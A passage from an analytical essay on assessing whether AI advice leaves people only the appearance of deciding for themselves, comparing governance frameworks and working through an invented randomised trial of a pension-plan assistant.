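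The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is guidance and not law, comes closest to describing apparent autonomy. It warns that people who rely too much on a system can have an "illusory" sense of meaningful oversight while the system performs most of the task. It also recommends considering how close the system is to the decision, whether people can override it, and whether built-in limits keep it within its intended scope. Its "zero questions" ask whether existing processes would work better. But organisations may answer with numbers, judgement or a mixture, so an office could follow the guidance by running a randomised trial or by holding a meeting.

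Subías-Beltrán and colleagues wrote 14 questions for people who build machine learning systems. Several require developers to explain how they know that something works. For example, developers who believe that the system's range of outcomes is rich enough for users to define their own decisions must explain how they validated this. They also observe that when people accept a system's answers as their own decisions, the system effectively gains the authority to decide. This is very close to apparent autonomy, but none of the 14 questions requires developers to find out who users think made the decision.

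A later framework by Subías-Beltrán and Irene Unceta has 39 questions and shares responsibility for them among managers, business teams, developers and designers. This is sensible because a developer may not know how an office uses the product. Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* describes the framework as treating autonomy as "a measurable design property", but the questions produce measurements only if somebody has to answer them with data.

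| Framework | Understanding | Competence | Delegation | The person's own belief | Measurement of effects on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI (ALTAI) | Yes, including a survey of users | Yes: lost skills and training | Partly: over-reliance, oversight and a stop button | Partly: whether people may be unsure if an algorithm decided | Only the survey of understanding |
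| Poretschkin and colleagues (Fraunhofer) | Yes, with knowledge tests as one option | Partly: whether users could take over, but not lost job skills | Yes: an explicit division of tasks | Partly: excessive trust, and whether people know that AI is in use | Mostly documents, with some working procedures |
| Council of Europe (HUDERIA) | Yes: operators' training and plain explanations | Partly: whether operators can intervene | Yes: overrides and limits on scope | Partly: the warning about illusory oversight | Optional |
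| Subías-Beltrán and colleagues (14 questions) | Yes, including how developers checked that users can follow explanations | Yes: the skills users need | Partly: decisions the system makes by default | Partly: whether the system can change how users see themselves | Some questions ask for validation but set no method |

### What an assessment needs

None of these frameworks compares evidence of who made a decision with people's beliefs about who made it. An assessment of apparent autonomy has to include that comparison, along with several things that only some of the frameworks mention.

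1. The assessor states a standard for when a decision is a person's own before seeing any results. Otherwise, a company that dislikes one verdict can look for a standard that gives another.
2. Each decision gets its own score. Someone may choose a pension plan carefully but leave the contribution rate to a box that the software has already filled in.
3. A randomised trial shows whether the AI's output changes what people choose.
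4. The assessor asks people who decided, and whether different advice would have changed their choice, then compares their answers with the trial.
5. People decide similar cases without the AI, once at the start and again months later, so that the assessor can detect a slow loss of skill.
6. Where the AI acts for someone, the assessor compares what it did with what the person authorised, and has the person try to reverse it. This covers much of what Mateescu's five conditions for delegation require, and a cancel button that nobody can find would fail.
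7. Another group gets advice from a human, because people also follow human advisers without noticing how much.
8. The assessor tolerates less steering as the stakes rise. The Council of Europe suggests weighing how grave a harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far anyone could undo it, and how likely it is.
9. The assessor is independent of the company and can see its usage data. A company that assesses itself can leave out awkward conversations.

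A small organisation may not be able to run all of these tests, but the randomised trial and the questions about belief are essential. Legal tests of human review can't replace them.

### An invented case: choosing a pension plan

Suppose an employer offers two pension plans. Plan A pays a guaranteed income for life, while the income from Plan B depends on investments. An AI assistant talks to each employee and recommends one of the plans. Its form sets the contribution rate to 6% by default, but employees can change it. The case and all its numbers are fictional.

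The employer runs a trial with 1,000 employees for whom independent advisers consider the plans about equally suitable. The assistant recommends A to a random 500 of them and B to the other 500. Everyone can change plans for free until the end of the year, when the choice becomes final. The assessor adopts Christman's standard in advance, and the employer agrees to redesign the assistant if disclosure alone makes more than 5% of employees change plans.

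When the assistant recommends A, 82% of employees choose A, compared with 32% when it recommends B. The recommendation therefore shifts the choice by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If nobody goes against the advice out of defiance, 32% of employees choose A whatever the assistant recommends, 18% choose B whatever it recommends, and 50% choose whichever option it recommends.

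Some people may defy the recommendation. If 5% did, 55% would have to follow it to produce the same results, so ignoring defiance doesn't overestimate the number of followers.

Afterwards, 85% of employees agree with the statement "I decided myself". Between 35% and 50% of employees therefore both followed the recommendation and said that they had decided. The share is 35% if the other 15% were all followers (50% minus 15%), and 50% if every follower agreed with the statement.

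The assessor can narrow this range by linking each employee's answer to their choice. Suppose 68% of the employees who were recommended A chose it and said they had decided, compared with 30% of those who were recommended B. The difference suggests that 38% of employees followed the advice and said they had decided. This assumes that people who would have chosen A anyway answer the same way under either recommendation. But going against advice could make them feel more in charge, in which case the true share is higher than 38%.

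#### Why these employees are only candidates

These employees may have only apparent autonomy, but the trial hasn't proved it for any of them. An employee who says "I decided myself" may mean that nobody forced them, which is true, or that they decided to let the assistant choose, which is delegation.

Others may have weighed the assistant's reasons and found them convincing. The plans are also about equally suitable, so letting the advice break the tie may be sensible.

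A more revealing question is "Would you have chosen the other plan if the assistant had recommended it?" Suppose 12% say yes. Since the trial suggests that about 50% would have, at least 38% are wrong about how the advice affected them. Their answers are better evidence of a mistaken belief than "I decided myself", because the trial results can contradict them. Some of these employees might still be content with their choice if they learned they were wrong.

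The assessor can't tell which employees were followers, either. About 500 of the 750 employees who took the recommended plan were followers, so each of the 750 has about a two-in-three chance of being one.

#### Comparison with a human adviser

To find out whether the assistant influences people more than a human adviser does, the assessor has human advisers recommend A or B at random to another 400 employees. These employees choose A 76% of the time when the adviser recommends it and 34% of the time when the adviser recommends B. The gap of 42 points is 8 points smaller than the assistant's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the trial doesn't show that the assistant has more influence.

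The difference in beliefs is clearer. Of the employees who had a human adviser, 70% say they decided themselves, compared with 85% of those who had the assistant. People may be less aware of the assistant's influence, or they may be more willing to give credit to a person than to software. The question about the other plan would help the assessor choose between these explanations.

#### What happens after disclosure

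The assessor now tells a random half of the original 1,000 employees that chance determined their recommendation, shows them the case for the other plan and lets them choose again. The other half can also choose again, but they get this information only afterwards. In the informed half, 15% switch plans, compared with 4% in the other half. Disclosure therefore raises switching by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If only followers react to the disclosure, it causes about 22% of them to switch.

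Someone who switches may still see her first decision as her own. A recommendation is normally evidence that a plan suits the person who gets it, so learning that it was random may give her good reason to reconsider. The assessor should ask people who switch why they did. Those who keep their plan may stand by it, or may simply not want to fill in another form.

The verdict depends on the standard.

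| Standard | What the trial shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No outside advice determines the choice | The recommendation determined it for about 50% | Half did not decide, but this is too strict, because it also counts against people who take a good doctor's advice |
| Frankfurt | Nothing direct; employees would have to say whether they are content with the motive they acted on | Contented employees decided, however strongly the assistant steered them |
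| Dworkin and Mele | How large the influence was, but not whether it subverted or bypassed people's judgement | Undecided without the conversations and a closer look at how employees reached their choices |
| Christman | About 11% switched because of disclosure | Up to about 11% failed the test, depending on why they switched; the rest passed only if they reflected freely |
| Raz | Both plans were real and employees knew about both | They had a choice, if two plans are an adequate range |
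| Mackenzie and Stoljar | Nothing about whether employees trust their own judgement or consult other people | Undecided |

A finding that the assessor could defend would be short:

> The assistant's recommendation determined the pension plan choice of about 50% of employees in the trial (±5 points). At least 35% of employees followed the recommendation and said they had decided themselves. About 11% (±4 points) changed plans because they learned how the recommendation arose, and this is above the agreed limit of 5%. Some of them may have changed for reasons other than rejecting how they first chose. The trial cannot identify which employees did not decide for themselves, and it does not show that the rest did. The results apply to employees for whom the plans were about equally suitable, and the trial did not test the contribution rate. The employer should have the assistant present the case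 for both plans before recommending either, then repeat the trial.

A newspaper might prefer "Half of staff only thought they chose their own pension", but the trial doesn't support that headline.

### Cost, gaming, paternalism and accuracy

#### Cost

A trial like this needs a lot of people. With only 40 employees, the margin of error on the 50-point effect would be about 26 points. A small employer can't get a useful answer alone, but the company that sells the assistant could run one trial across many employers. Interviews and human advisers would cost more than changing the software's recommendation, so assessors could save money by keeping the full set of tests for important decisions. An app that identifies birds, for example, wouldn't need a randomised trial. The Council of Europe similarly lets organisations stop an assessment early when a system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights.

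The employees also bear a risk, since chance determines the advice they get. That is acceptable when the options are about equally good and people can change their minds. It would be wrong to recommend a clearly unsuitable pension or the wrong medical treatment at random. Assessors will therefore have the best evidence about choices between similarly good options, and less about decisions where bad advice would do the most damage. They can partly fill this gap with hypothetical cases, though people may take those less seriously.

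#### Gaming

A company could improve its test results without improving its assistant. It could run the trial with employees who have already made up their minds and so barely react to recommendations. It could also have the assistant begin with "This is entirely your decision", which might make people feel more committed to their plan and less likely to switch after disclosure.

A banner reading "Our AI chose this plan for you" might reduce the number of employees who say they decided, while half the employees still followed the advice. This would be partly a trick, but people who believed the banner would at least know they were relying on the assistant. An employee who wanted to choose for herself would still need a fair account of both plans.

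Users can distort an assessment too. Xu and colleagues point out that people learn which personal disclosures make a system restrict them. If a chatbot became less helpful when users admitted to depending on it, they would stop admitting it and the records would understate dependence. An independent assessor should therefore choose the participants, test the version the public uses, and repeat the trial after major updates. The measurements shouldn't automatically trigger restrictions on the participants.

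#### Paternalism towards satisfied users

In the informed half, 425 of the 500 employees kept their plan after learning how they got their recommendation. An assessor who tells those 425 that the decision wasn't theirs seems to be putting a theory above their own account of their lives.

Xu and colleagues describe a similar danger in rules that protect "vulnerable groups". Once a company has labelled someone as vulnerable, it can use the label to justify overriding what she says she needs. People who fit no category may get no protection, even when they are in trouble. Xu and colleagues would have a system respond to what is happening in a conversation and let the extra protection end when the situation changes. They would still consider whether someone belongs to a group such as children, because some risks to children may never show in what they write.

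This objection is convincing against remedies that take choices away. The employer shouldn't cancel the pensions of people who are happy with them, and it couldn't pick out the right people anyway. The objection is much weaker against testing and disclosure, which leave people free to keep their plans. Employees who want to know how the assistant affected them can't find out without a trial. Their satisfaction doesn't rule out a problem, since Claude users gave especially high ratings to conversations that Sharma and colleagues had flagged.

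A compulsory pause before choosing is harder to judge. It would burden every employee in order to help some of them, and an employee who has knowingly asked the assistant to choose may reasonably find it insulting. The employer could let her skip the pause, as long as she can still change plans later.

Experts disagree about who is primarily responsible for preventing the problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant named users, and relied on them to apply AI literacy and critical thinking when they delegate. Another named the developers of general-purpose AI, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep.

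The pension case supports giving developers at least a large share of the responsibility, though employees are still responsible for reading what they sign. Similar groups of employees chose differently because the software recommended different plans, and no individual employee could have seen that pattern.

#### Trade-offs with accuracy

An employer that reduces the assistant's influence could leave employees with worse pensions. Suppose that, outside the trial, one plan is better for each employee. The assistant identifies the better plan 90% of the time, and employees choosing alone do so 65% of the time. If half of them follow the assistant and half choose alone, 77.5% get the better plan. If a redesign reduces the share of followers to 30%, only 72.5% get it, which leaves 50 more people in every 1,000 with the worse plan.

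The employer can correct employees' beliefs about the assistant without discouraging them from taking good advice. It could tell them how often the assistant has been right and ask whether they want to rely on it. Those who say yes have knowingly delegated the choice. Others may trust the assistant less and choose worse plans, so the employer should also measure that effect.

The 90% figure also depends on what "better" means. A guaranteed income may be worth more to someone who lies awake worrying about money, even if she would probably end up richer with investments. The assistant can take this into account only if she tells it, and she may not have thought about it. Giving her time to think about it could improve both her autonomy and the recommendation.

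### Missing data and what companies disclose

Outsiders rarely have the data for an assessment like this. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks, and on how well safeguards work in practice. Policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems, and better data on how people actually use those systems would help.

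The companies involved also share little information with one another. In the pension case, the developer of the underlying model might know how it behaved in other tests, the seller of the assistant would have the conversation records, and the employer would know who changed plans. An assessor would need all three to cooperate.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, and from a random 100 of the next 900, for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks. Only four of the 100 largest acknowledged the loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI and losing control to it. Six acknowledged over-reliance or unsafe use, while 41 acknowledged discrimination.

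None of the smaller companies in the sample acknowledged the loss of human agency. The estimate for the largest 1,000 companies is therefore 0.4%, although the true figure could be as high as about 3%. The four companies that acknowledged this loss were all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Employers in other sectors also use AI to make decisions about people, but their public documents gave no sign that they had considered this risk.

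A company may do nothing about a risk it mentions, or may manage a risk without disclosing it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action on AI risks, but seldom in enough detail to link the action to a particular risk. The sample excludes several developers of the most capable models because they are not publicly traded. The figures are good evidence that large companies rarely discuss the loss of human agency in public, but they don't show how many are trying to prevent it.

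Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and state which safeguards address each one. They cite research which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to publish the figures. Emissions are easier to report than AI risks because companies can count them in tonnes. The seller of a pension assistant could begin by reporting how much the assistant's recommendation changes what people choose, and how many of those people think it made no difference.
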